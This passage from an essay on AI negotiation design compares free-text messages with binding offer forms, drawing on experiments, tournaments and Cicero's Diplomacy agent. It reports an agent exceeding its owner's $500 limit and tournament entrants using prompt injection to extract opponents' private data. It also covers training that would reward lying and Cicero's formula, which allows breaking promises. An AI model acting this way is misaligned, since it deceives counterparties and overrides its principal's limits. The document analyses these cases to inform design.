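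In one version, each B received a blank sheet before the decisions and could write anything on it except identifying details. A B who broke this rule received only the $5 show-up fee. With messages, the share of As who went in rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and the share of Bs who chose to cooperate rose from 44 to 67 per cent. Each group had fewer than 50 pairs, but both increases are large.

A button marked "I promise" may not provide the same benefit. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, tested a similar option by replacing the blank sheet with a bare promise that B could send or withhold. These promises were much less effective than free messages. A ready-made sentence may look less sincere, or its sender may feel less bound by it.

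The game's payoff sheet listed every possible deal, so the players had no missing issue to discover. B's message must therefore have helped by making A more trusting or B more trustworthy. This benefit differs from the one in the repeat-order example, and it may depend on feelings such as guilt that designers can't assume their agents have.

A second experiment, *Let's Talk* (Brandts, Ellman and Charness, 2016), is closer to contract design. Buyers and sellers traded under rigid or flexible contracts. The seller's costs could rise after the contract was made, and the seller then chose a quality that no one could enforce. A flexible contract let the buyer raise the price if costs rose, but the two sides could then disagree about how much was fair. Rigid contracts did better without communication, but when the two sides could chat freely, flexible contracts did better and produced much higher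 earnings.

The reversal could have been misleading if the most cooperative people had chosen flexible contracts. Brandts and colleagues ran further sessions designed to rule out this selection and found a similar shift. In *Choosing and Not Choosing with and without Communication*, Charness and Ellman reproduce the instructions for their contract experiments. The chat and no-chat versions differ only in the paragraph about communication, so a difference between the groups that received them is hard to attribute to anything but the chat.

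When the experimenters restricted what people could send, most of the benefit vanished, although sellers with flexible contracts earned slightly more, according to an abstract of the study in Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam*. The free chats seem to have worked because people stated how much more the buyer would pay if costs rose, and because they built good rapport.

A form could capture the expectation of an increase. Once the designer knows that the parties need to agree on one, a field for the amount makes the expectation explicit and easier to check. Rapport would be harder to put in a field, and it's not clear that two programs need any.

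### Agents that learned from dialogue

The first attempts to give software the same freedom faced the more basic problem of producing sensible sentences. Lewis and colleagues, at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology, collected 5,808 negotiations between people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each pair had to split a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, and the full set was worth 10 to each of them. The pair could write what they liked until one of them marked the conversation as finished. Both then recorded the division separately, and if their records differed, neither scored anything.

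The researchers trained a neural network to predict the words and the final division directly from these conversations. Earlier systems usually translated each sentence into a formal code first, so people had to label the training dialogues with that code. The new model needed no labels. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, because it was trained to imitate people rather than to win.

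They tried two remedies. With reinforcement learning, the agent practised against another model and became more likely to write whatever had led to a high score. With planning, which the paper calls "dialogue rollouts", the agent drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result. The table gives the results against human partners.

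| Agent | Agent's score | Human's score | Sessions with agreement | Efficient deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Scores count a failed session as zero, and the last column gives the share of agreed deals that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. When the agent with both remedies reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 to the human's 7.1. But people walked away from it so often that its overall score was slightly below that of the agent that only imitated. Against the imitation model, the agent with both remedies had scored 8.3 and reached agreement 94.4 per cent of the time. The imitation model eventually gave in when the agent kept rephrasing the same demand, but people did not.

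The agents also had trouble distinguishing talk from agreement. Some messages began with "Deal" or "I agree" but then contained a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suspect the model had learned that people rarely keep bargaining after a message that starts this way. One of Albayaydh and Zhao's much newer agents made a similar mistake.

Reinforcement learning created another difficulty. When both agents learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language, because the score depended only on how they divided the items and did not reward them for staying intelligible to people. To limit the drift, the researchers froze one agent as a copy of the imitation model and retrained the other on the human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The second agent's language still became slightly less predictable from human examples, though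 the researchers note that this could reflect different bargaining choices and not just worse English.

Drift matters for enforcement because the case for free text depends on someone being able to understand it later. If two agents have come to use "two balls" in a sense only they understand, the transcript won't help an arbitrator.

Designers now usually start from a general language model and give it instructions in ordinary words. Such an agent's language doesn't drift between sessions, because nobody is retraining it. The drift could return if a firm trained two agents together and rewarded them only for the value of their deals. For most designers, the harder problem is now getting a fluent agent to obey its owner. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to $900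 and committed the buyer to paying it. A program that compared a price field with the buyer's limit would have blocked the purchase.

### The MIT competition

The largest test of agents that bargain in free text is a tournament that researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University ran in early 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports 180,098 negotiations between agents designed by 278 people from more than 40 countries. Each entrant wrote a prompt rather than bargaining software, and the organisers ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. About a fifth of the entrants had no computer science experience.

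Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and their agents then bargained over a table in a preliminary round. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios. One was the sale of a chair, where price was the only issue, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two, a rental contract and an employment contract, had several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other. In these, an agent could concede a minor issue in return for a major one, which negotiation researchers call logrolling.

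The organisers judged agents on four measures:

- Value claimed was the gap between the agreed price and the agent's best outside alternative, or in the contract scenarios, the points it earned.
- Value created was the two sides' combined points, and applied only to the contracts.
- Subjective value was the other agent's rating of the fairness, relationship, outcome and process.
- Efficiency, in a different sense from the share of surplus, was the number of messages, with fewer counting as better.

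An agent that failed to reach a deal scored zero for value claimed in price negotiations and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in the contract scenarios. Because programs supplied the subjective ratings, the researchers compared simulated ratings with human ones and found a correlation of 0.576, which is useful but far from exact.

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own. An agent could score high on both. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives the example of "Therapist 2.0", whose prompt put rapport above everything else but also told the agent to extract as much value as possible. It did well on both the deals and the ratings. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", was told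 to use ruthless tactics and claimed little value because so many opponents walked away.

Across all agents, warmth was associated with better results on every main outcome, but excluding the failed sessions changes this pattern.

| Trait | All sessions | Only sessions that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | More points, more value claimed, more value created, better ratings | Fewer points, no clear effect on value created |
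| Dominance | More value claimed on price | More points, more value claimed on price |

Warm agents did better mainly because they reached more deals, which can outweigh worse terms. Suppose a warm agent agrees in 90 per cent of its contract sessions and averages 1,500 points per deal, while a tough agent agrees in 60 per cent and averages 1,800. If each session without a deal earns 500 points, the warm agent averages 1,400 points per session and the tough one 1,280. The order could have been different if walking away had been worth more. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with bad treatment.

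The prompt for the overall winner, "NegoMate", made it prepare before bargaining. It worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away, and kept these notes hidden from its opponent. It earned the most points in the contract scenarios and received the second-best ratings. Much of its success may have come from this private reasoning, which an agent limited to formal offers could do just as well. Some entrants used prompt injection, text that a model mistakes for instructions from its operator, to make opponents reveal private information.

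### Did the words cause the deals?

Vaccaro and colleagues also examined the language in the transcripts. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked their opponents more and used more positive words, and all three behaviors were associated with more deals. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which were associated with more failures to reach a deal.

Gratitude and questions probably accompany agreement partly because the course of a negotiation affects what the parties say. Negotiators tend to thank each other after they have settled, so a successful session will contain more thanks even if the thanks achieved nothing. Conversations may also be long because the parties can't agree.

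Differences in bargaining could explain other parts of the pattern. The organisers didn't assign warmth at random; it came with whatever else an entrant wrote in the prompt, and a model told to be kind may also make larger concessions. Warm agents earned fewer points per deal, which fits this explanation. Concessions make agreement more likely even without messages. If two silent sellers face buyers whose limits are spread evenly between 60 and 100, a seller that never goes below 90 can reach a deal with a quarter of them, while one that will go down to 70 can reach a deal with three quarters. If the second seller also wrote friendlier messages, the data would show a link between friendliness and deals even if the friendliness had no effect.

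Even proof that tone has an effect would not test the main argument for free text. The organisers decided in advance what would earn points, so an agent that thought of something like the repeat order would have earned none for it. Sessions were also independent, so agents had no later dealings in which to keep or break a promise.

Random assignment could settle the question of tone. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes an experiment that randomly assigns pairs of people to bargain without AI help, with AI suggestions that only improve their fluency, or with AI suggestions that also make them sound warmer or more dominant. To test whether agents need text at all, researchers have to run the same bargaining problem with and without a text channel, as they have done for a house sale and supply-chain contracts.

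## The case for free messages beside a binding offer

In a two-channel design, agents can write anything they like, but only a formal act, such as accepting an offer submitted through the form, creates a deal. If one agent writes "could you do 80?" and the other replies "80 might work", neither is committed, whereas with free text alone it would be unclear whether they had agreed.

Separating messages from binding offers also makes it safer to explore possible terms. If any sentence could bind the buyer, it has to be careful with hypothetical questions, because the seller might reply "done" to a price the buyer was only asking about. When only the offer form binds, the buyer can ask about a price of 72 without committing to it. The drawback is that the messages are cheap talk, so an agent can write one thing while offering another.

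### Commands for offers and messages

Bergemann and colleagues built a simulator of single-item sales in which agents act only by issuing commands. Each turn has a private part for the agent's reasoning and a part for commands, which the simulator carries out.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `make_offer` | Proposes a price, with a slot for a side offer |
| `respond_to_offer` | Accepts or rejects the opponent's offer |
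| `send_message` | Sends text to the opponent |
| `search_price` | Looks up past market prices |
| `quit_negotiation` | Ends the session without a deal |
| `wait_for_response` | Ends the turn |

The seller posts a list price, the buyer goes first, and they take turns for up to ten rounds. A buyer might write "similar ones sell for 70" and then offer 75 through `make_offer`. The simulator takes 75 as the bid and ignores the 70 in the message.

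When offers take this form, a program can score a session without another language model as judge. Suppose the seller in the delivery example, whose cost is 65, offers one-week delivery at 110 and then at 95. It has given up 15 of the 45 it was asking above cost, a concession of 33 per cent. If they settle at 82, the seller gets 17 of the surplus of 35, or 49 per cent. If the seller accepts 60, the program records a violation, which means an agent has agreed to a deal that is worse for it than no deal. These calculations use both sides' private limits, which the experimenters know because they set them. An arbitrator who had only the log could establish the price and that it was accepted, but not which side gained more.

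The side offer is a weak point in the scoring. The instructions encourage agents to explore bonuses and bundles, but the utility formula counts only the price. If the buyer in the delivery example promised its repeat order in the side offer, the promise would appear in the log but not affect the score.

Automatic scoring made it practical to run 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions, while the others opened at about twice their cost. It closed 95.6 per cent of the sales in which a deal was possible and took 77 per cent of the surplus in them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It got only 24.3 per cent of the surplus and also had the lowest closing rate of any buyer, 86.4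 per cent.

When no price suited both sides, o3 almost never accepted a bad deal as a buyer, but GPT-4.1 sellers facing it sold below cost in 11.5 per cent of sessions. It is unclear from the log whether o3's messages or its low offers caused this, since every agent could send both. The agents had instructions to calculate their utility before each decision, yet some still sold at a loss. A price check before acceptance, like the one that would have stopped the $900 iPhone purchase, would have blocked all of these sales.

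### What the training rewarded

A score that a program can compute can also serve as a training signal. Bergemann and colleagues trained two open models from the Qwen3 family, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. First the models learned to imitate sessions in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with itself. Then they practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. A model played each case eight times and became more likely to repeat what it had done in the runs that scored above the average for that case. The score was

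R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share.

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The first two measure whether the agent's commands were readable and whether they ran. Consistency falls if the agent accepts a worse deal than one it has already rejected, or proposes terms worse than the opponent has already turned down. The surplus share is zero if there is no deal. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1:

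| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's share of the surplus as buyer | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Larger model's deal rate as seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Smaller model's sales below cost when no price suited both | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The models learned to hold out for better terms through imitation, but reinforcement learning then taught them to close deals, and on most measures they ended within two percentage points of where they began. The researchers attribute this reversal to the scoring, which gave a seller zero for surplus whether it walked away or sold below cost. A seller that could not make a profitable deal therefore had no reason to prefer walking away. Against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training, the smaller model's sales below cost rose to 6.5 per cent. The researchers suggest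 an explicit penalty for such deals.

Holding out was not clearly better either. Before training, the larger model as seller reached a deal in 97.3 per cent of cases and took 39.4 per cent of the surplus in those deals, or 38 per cent of the total surplus available. After imitation training, it reached a deal in only 49.3 per cent of cases. Trained sellers took at most 68 per cent of the surplus in any price band, so the larger model earned no more than 34 per cent of the total.

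The score doesn't depend on whether the messages were true, so an agent that got a better price by lying about its costs would have scored higher. A formal record makes the deal easy to measure, but a designer who trains an agent on that measurement alone is training it to write whatever gets a better price.

### Bargaining with people

In the Human-Agent Negotiation league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), agents negotiate with people. The rules in ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) add text to alternating offers. On each turn, an agent receives text, a proposal or both, and returns a decision to accept, reject or end the session. With a rejection, it can send a counter-offer and text. The decision is separate from the text, so an agent that writes "sounds good to me" but returns a rejection has not accepted. Each strategy must also be compatible with ordinary alternating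 offers.

The person bargains through a web page with controls for offers, counter-offers and text messages. The page also charts how much the offers so far are worth to the person, to encourage rational choices. ANAC (2026) opened it to entrants in May so that they could try negotiating as the human. The best human negotiators win prizes too, and only a person's best sessions count, so that early practice doesn't lower the score.

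The organisers rank agents by the utility they earn against people, and separately evaluate how those people perceived them. The rules provide for an optional first round against language models playing people with different personalities, then qualifying and final rounds with people recruited online. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes this edition of the league as its first full one. At a conference in Bremen on 20 August, the organisers announced winners for both individual advantage and subjective evaluation. Judging the two separately makes sense because an agent can win good terms by pressing so hard that its partner would not deal with it again.

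The automated tournaments held during the season did not decide the winners, but they show how much chance affects such rankings. In the run reported in ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*, each agent played 24 sessions. The leader averaged 5,948 points and the agent in tenth place averaged 5,014. The leader's results had a standard deviation of 4,172, which gives its average a standard error of about 850. Luck could easily explain the gap. Under the same version number, an agent called CivicHAN finished 22nd in one run and 6th in another.

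The tables also list a time for each agent. NegotiatorX, which came first in three of the runs, always took less than a tenth of a second, while others took more than a minute. If these figures measure computing time, NegotiatorX can't have been calling a large language model during its sessions, and any text it sent probably came from templates. In that case, agents didn't need fluent conversation to score high in these runs, though it may matter more to human partners.

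### When the message and the field disagree

Suppose the seller writes "you'll have it within one week" but, in the same turn, submits an offer of 80 with the delivery field set to three weeks. The buyer accepts. If the field governs, the payoffs are the same as when the seller promised delivery "soon" and took three weeks. The seller may have planned the mismatch, or its language model may have filled in the wrong value. The log would look the same either way, so the designer needs a rule that doesn't depend on the reason.

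The simplest rule is that the field overrides the message. A program can apply it without reading the message, and the buyer can protect itself by calculating its utility from the field alone. It would then see that the offer is worth 5 to it, not 20, and could reply with a formal offer of 80 for one week. The seller's trick would only waste a turn. But sellers still gain from misleading messages under this rule whenever some buyers rely on them.

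The rule is also harsh on honest mistakes. If both sides wanted delivery in one week, they are now committed to a deal that creates 25 of surplus instead of 35. They could both gain by switching to one-week delivery at a new price between 85 and 95, but the buyer would then pay extra to correct the seller's error.

A designer could instead have a program check each message and return the offer if any terms in the message differ from those in the offer fields. This catches the error before anyone accepts, when correcting it takes only one turn. But the program then has to interpret free text, which the separate offer field was supposed to make unnecessary. For example, it could wrongly reject an offer of three weeks at 80 accompanied by the message "I could do one week at 90, but at 80 it would have to be three", because the message also mentions one week.

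False alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the checker is fairly good. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 offers contain a mismatch, and the checker catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the sound offers. It will correctly return 18 offers and wrongly return 49. In a session limited to ten rounds, the wrongly returned offers could prevent some pairs from reaching a deal. An agent that wants to mislead can also get past the checker by writing "very soon" instead of "one week". A warning that asks both sides to confirm the delivery date would do less damage than a rejection, because after a false alarm they would only have to confirm the date and wouldn't lose a turn.

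The third possibility is to use the text to interpret the field, which works well when the field is unclear. If the form offers "one week" without specifying when the week starts, and the seller wrote "counting from the day you pay", an arbitrator can use that message to settle the date. But using the text this way works badly when it contradicts the field. If a message can change three weeks in the form to one, a party that regrets a deal has a reason to search the transcript for a helpful sentence, and a program that releases payment can no longer rely on the form.

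Combining these rules seems better than using any one alone. The field should prevail over a message that contradicts it, an arbitrator should be able to use messages to fill in what the field leaves open, and a checker should warn both sides before acceptance. Courts have their own rules about earlier conversations and written contracts, which may override the designer's. The combined rules still don't cover the repeat order if the form has no field for it, because the message then has no field to contradict or explain.

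### Offers with ten terms

Longer forms also risk binding an agent to a term it did not write. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in, warranty and colour. Each proposal was a JSON template, a standard format of named fields that programs can read.

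A language model that has to repeat ten values every turn may leave some out. The system can fill each missing term from the previous offer, which keeps messages short and offers complete, but also treats leaving out a term as agreeing to its previous value.

Suppose the seller offers one-week delivery at 95 and the buyer counters with three-week delivery at 70. The seller then writes "I can come down to 80" and submits only the new price. If the program fills the delivery field from the last offer in the session, which was the buyer's, the seller has offered three weeks and the buyer gains 5 by accepting. If it uses the seller's own last offer, the seller has offered one week and the buyer gains 20.

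Requiring every offer to be complete avoids the problem, but the program will have to return some offers for correction. If a designer prefers to have the program fill the gaps, it should show both agents the completed offer, with the carried-over values marked, before either can accept it.

Even a complete and accurate offer may be a poor one. Much of the case for adding messages is that agents can use them to learn what the other side values and then make better offers. To test whether knowing the other side's priorities leads to better offers, Cosentino and colleagues gave a ranked list of them to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 trials in each condition. When both had the list, their combined utility rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal deal counts as 1. When only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when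 neither did.

The researchers compared each agent's private reasoning with the changes in its offers. They found that informed agents often identified the other side's priorities early, but then moved towards what the other side wanted without asking for enough in return. In the delivery example, a seller that learned the buyer wanted the goods quickly might change its offer from three weeks at 70 to one week at 70. This raises the buyer's gain from 15 to 30 and cuts the seller's from 10 to 5. If the seller had asked for 80 for one-week delivery, both sides would have gained more than under the three-week offer.

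Requiring the agents to state what they would give and ask for before each offer made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the final deals more efficient. The final terms followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed what the agents valued. The researchers ran the main experiments with a Qwen3 model from 2025 and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Stronger models may make better use of what they learn, but these results weaken the assumption that a message channel will improve offers just because it carries useful information.

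### Filling in the form afterwards

A designer could also omit the offer field and have a program extract the terms from the transcript at the end of the session, much as *PieArena* does. The agents can then talk without interruption, and the designer can decide later which terms to record.

The risk is that the program misreads the conversation. Bergemann and colleagues call extraction by language models "unreliable" but give no error rate. The keyword search in Albayaydh and Zhao's free conversations missed about 7 per cent of the agreements in one group, though a language model would probably have recognised agreements phrased differently.

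The more terms a deal has, the more likely a model is to misread at least one. If it reads each term correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get both terms of the delivery deal right 96 per cent of the time, but all ten terms of the car sale only 82 per cent of the time. Accuracy per term can therefore make an extraction system look much safer than it is, so a buyer or seller should ask how often it gets the whole deal right.

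Some transcripts don't contain every term the model has to extract. If the seller promised delivery "soon" and the buyer agreed, a model that has to fill in a number of days will make one up, and the completed form will look as if the parties had chosen that number. The program should be able to leave a field blank so that the parties can see what they have not settled.

One useful check is to have each side record the terms separately, as Lewis and colleagues did with their human negotiators. If the buyer writes "one week" and the seller writes "three," the mismatch shows that they don't have a deal. Matching records are weaker evidence of agreement when both agents run on the same model, because the agents may misread a sentence in the same way.

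When the terms are extracted matters more than who or what extracts them. If a program extracts them after the parties are bound, any error can lead to a dispute, and each side has a reason to defend the reading that favours it. If the program drafts the form first and the deal takes effect only when both sides accept the draft, either side can correct a wrong date while it is still free to walk away. The draft then serves as the binding offer, and the agents need to fill in the form only once.

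## How Cicero tied free text to planned moves

In a two-channel design, both parties can see the formal offer. A designer can also put a formal layer inside the agent, where one component picks a move in a fixed format and another writes a message consistent with that move. The best-known agent of this kind is Cicero, which Meta entered in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. The formal layer kept Cicero's messages largely consistent with its planned moves, but the other players couldn't see those plans or hold Cicero to them.

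### Choosing the move before the words

Lewis and colleagues had found that an agent's English can drift when reinforcement learning rewards it only for the deals it gets. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, avoided this by leaving the wording out of the reinforcement learning. In their agent, a parser reduces each incoming message to a coarse dialogue act, so "I am willing to pay $15" becomes `propose(price=15)`. A manager chooses the next act based on the acts so far. A generator then finds a human-written sentence that suits the act and the conversation, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the number.

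The parser uses keyword rules to recognise fewer than ten kinds of act. An act only roughly describes a message, so the generator also reads the whole conversation. For example, if the act is `inform`, only the conversation shows what the other side asked.

The researchers collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over real listings from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. They trained several agents on these conversations and had people bargain with them. One agent was trained to get a better price by choosing individual words. Three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of its output, and its partners rated it 1.7 out of 5 for behaving like a reasonable human. An agent trained for the same goal but choosing dialogue acts scored 2.8, while human partners scored 4.3.

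The second agent wrote better English but was still not a good negotiator. It learned to insist on its price, and only 22 per cent of its conversations ended in a deal, compared with 91 per cent between people. The acts were readable to people, so the researchers could also write rules for them by hand. An agent with a hand-written rule to split the difference on price reached a deal 75 per cent of the time and scored 3.6.

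The acts also leave out important terms. In one of the human conversations, a buyer offers $225 for a television if the seller delivers it, and the seller agrees. The parser records `counter(225)`, and the formal offer at the end contains only the price, so the promise to deliver appears only in the chat.

### The definition of an intent

Diplomacy suits this approach better than Craigslist does because the game already has an exact notation for every order a player can give. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves its sender and recipient would most likely make if no further dialogue occurred after the message was received. These moves cover the current turn and several later ones.

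Suppose Cicero plays France and plans to enter Burgundy with German support. The intent might contain the French order `MAR - BUR`, which sends the army in Marseilles to Burgundy, and the German order `MUN S MAR - BUR`, which has the army in Munich support that move. The message might be "Could you support me into Burgundy?" An agent using DAIDE would send Germany the orders themselves, but Cicero sends only the English message.

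The intent includes the recipient's moves even though the recipient hasn't agreed to them, so a request has an intent just as a promise does. The condition that the conversation stops matters because players often change their plans after a later message, and their final orders may have little to do with an earlier proposal.

Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that could cover a third player's moves or set the tone of a message. They decided against these because they are harder to infer from human messages, are harder for a planner to choose, and could push the language model into situations unlike its training data.

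### Labelling human messages

The developers had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy, but the players had not recorded what they intended by each one. The orders the players eventually gave would have been an unreliable substitute, though the easiest one to use, because the sender might have been lying or a later message might have changed the plan.

To deal with lies, the developers trained a model to predict orders from conversations and removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest "lie scores" from its training data. They based each turn's score on how likely a player would be to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn" (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). This probably removed the lies that people complain about and left in many that they don't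 notice.

Because players could change their plans later in a conversation, Cicero's developers cut off each conversation at the message they wanted to label. They then added two invented messages in which each player tells the other "I've entered those orders". The model therefore predicted what the players would do if they had just agreed to what the message proposed.

The developers checked the labels on a small set of hand-annotated messages. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", a correct label must include the order `A MUN - BUR`. The predicted labels included the right orders 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method. The test does not penalise a label for including moves that the message never mentioned.

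The developers then trained the dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to reproduce each human message given the conversation, the board and the label. Because the model learned how messages depend on intents, the developers could change what it wrote by changing the intent. In one opening position, they gave it a plan in which England takes Belgium with French help, and it wrote a request for France's support. It wrote an offer of support when the plan had England helping France take Belgium.

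Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations, before any filtering.

| Version | Fits the board | Fits the agent's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| With the board | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| With the board and intents | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Intents reduced the number of messages that didn't fit the plan from 21 to 9. The experts who judged the messages were co-authors of the study and had picked the situations because they were interesting, but they didn't know which version had produced each message.

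### How the planner trades value against human habits

During a game, a planner supplies the intents. It starts from a model that imitates human players and predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation. Imitation alone would copy people's mistakes, while an agent that practised only against itself would find strong moves but might play in ways that human allies don't expect.

The planning method, called piKL, therefore assumes that each player i wants a good result but also tends to play as people do. It looks for a policy πᵢ, meaning a probability for each possible set of orders, that maximises

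Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the value the player expects when the others follow π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is the imitation model's policy. D_KL measures how far the player's policy departs from τᵢ, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. The planner predicts human-like play when λ is large and the play with the highest expected value for the player when λ is small.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each set of orders a probability proportional to the product of its probability under τᵢ and exp(value/λ). Suppose Germany has promised France peace. The imitation model gives an 80 per cent chance that Germany keeps the promise and a 20 per cent chance that it attacks, and attacking would raise Germany's value by 0.02.

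| λ | Predicted chance that Germany attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 40% |
| 0.005 | 93% |

Cicero has no separate step for deciding whether Germany is lying. A friendly message from Germany makes peace more likely under the imitation model, but Cicero can still predict an attack if Germany would gain enough from it. Cicero uses a range of λ values to predict other players' moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, as France, has offered to stop fighting England. If England agrees and asks Cicero to pull back its fleet, Cicero predicts that England will retreat and does as it agreed. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts an attack and defends itself. If England agrees but asks Cicero to empty two important provinces, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

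Cicero chooses its own orders a by a similar rule, maximising

uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) + λ × log τᵢ(a), with λ = 0.003.

This λ is smaller than the values Cicero uses to predict other players, so Cicero can depart more freely from human habits. Suppose Cicero has promised peace, and the imitation model assigns peace 95 times the probability of an attack. This gives peace an advantage of 0.003 × log 95, or about 0.014. Cicero will prefer any attack that raises its expected value by more than that. If value is on the same scale as the game score, where an average player gets 0.143, the advantage is about a tenth of an average score. The formula has no term for the promise itself, which matters only because people who have promised peace usually keep it.

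### From a plan to a message

For its own part of the intent, Cicero uses the orders it currently plans to give. For the recipient's part, it picks the recipient's plausible move that is best for Cicero. A move counts as plausible if the planner and a model of human intents both assign it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely move.

Suppose both sources give Germany a 50 per cent chance of holding in Munich, 20 per cent of supporting France into Burgundy, and 2 per cent of leaving Munich undefended. Cicero might gain most if Germany left Munich undefended, but that move falls below the 5 per cent cut-off, so Cicero asks Germany to support France into Burgundy. An imitation model fills in the moves for later turns.

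Before Cicero sends a message, a series of filters can reject it. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense, and in the league games they rejected 53 per cent of the messages the model generated. Another filter checks whether the message would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely, a sign that it contradicts the plan.

The developers report that this second filter caught 65 per cent of contradictions and rejected 24 per cent of other messages. Brown and colleagues add that the sample of 1,013 messages contained only 20 contradictions, so the filter caught 13. With so few contradictions, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. The filter also rejected roughly 240 messages that contained no contradiction. These results would be poor for a program that returns binding offers, but Cicero could write another message when the filter rejected one.

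A third filter estimates how each message would affect the recipient's moves, and therefore Cicero's prospects. When the stakes are high enough, it discards the three worst of eight candidate messages. The developers added this filter because messages based on Cicero's real plan may reveal to an enemy where Cicero is about to attack.

Cicero played 40 games with five-minute negotiation periods between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. The opponents learned only after the study that one player was a program. These scores measure how well the whole system played, not how much of its success came from the messages.

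### Control for the developer, no guarantee for the other player

A formal offer from France and an intent can contain exactly the same moves, but Germany can read and accept only the offer. The intent stays inside Cicero, and Germany receives just an English sentence, which may be much vaguer than the plan behind it.

Cicero also recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message. Suppose it plans to stay out of Burgundy and tells Germany so. Italy then proposes a joint attack there, and the planner switches to that plan. Cicero does not have to tell Germany, and at the end of the turn it plays its most recent plan. The message was accurate when Cicero sent it, but Germany relied on a promise that Cicero then broke.

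Germany will see from the orders if Cicero breaks its promise, but nothing forces Cicero to keep it. An intent leaves every move available to both players, including the one who never agreed to it, whereas the contracts that Kramár and colleagues tested at DeepMind removed moves from an agent's options.

Critics of FIPA's message definitions objected that outsiders can't inspect what an agent intends. Cicero's intents solve this problem for its developer because they are ordinary game orders. Anyone with a complete log could compare each message with Cicero's plan at the time. This could help distinguish a lie from a change of plan, if the other players trusted the developer to keep an honest log.

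The log would still leave out much of what people negotiate about. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the "expressive power" of their intents limited their control over when Cicero revealed information strategically, asked questions or explained its actions. Although intents included later turns, Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of moves on the current turn and did not model how a message might affect its relationship with another player over the game. The language model could write "help me now and I'll help you next year", but the planner could not work out what that promise was worth. Similarly, if an offer form has no field for repeat orders, the buyer's promise of one can't be counted as part of the offer.

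### Turning the conversations back into moves

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what Cicero's messages had contributed in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Cicero wrote messages from planned moves, and they reversed that process by extracting moves from messages. To do this, they first trained a parser to turn the English text into Abstract Meaning Representation, a formal notation for the meaning of sentences.

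People annotated 8,878 pieces of Diplomacy conversation to train the parser. About half mentioned no move. Only 598 contained all the information needed, while the rest left out details such as which unit would move or what a player was agreeing to. The players could usually infer these details from the board. Training raised the parser's score for matching the human annotations from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100, but it still made many errors.

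The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Before each round of talks, people entered the moves they were planning. For Cicero, the researchers used its initial intents. They could now define two outcomes precisely:

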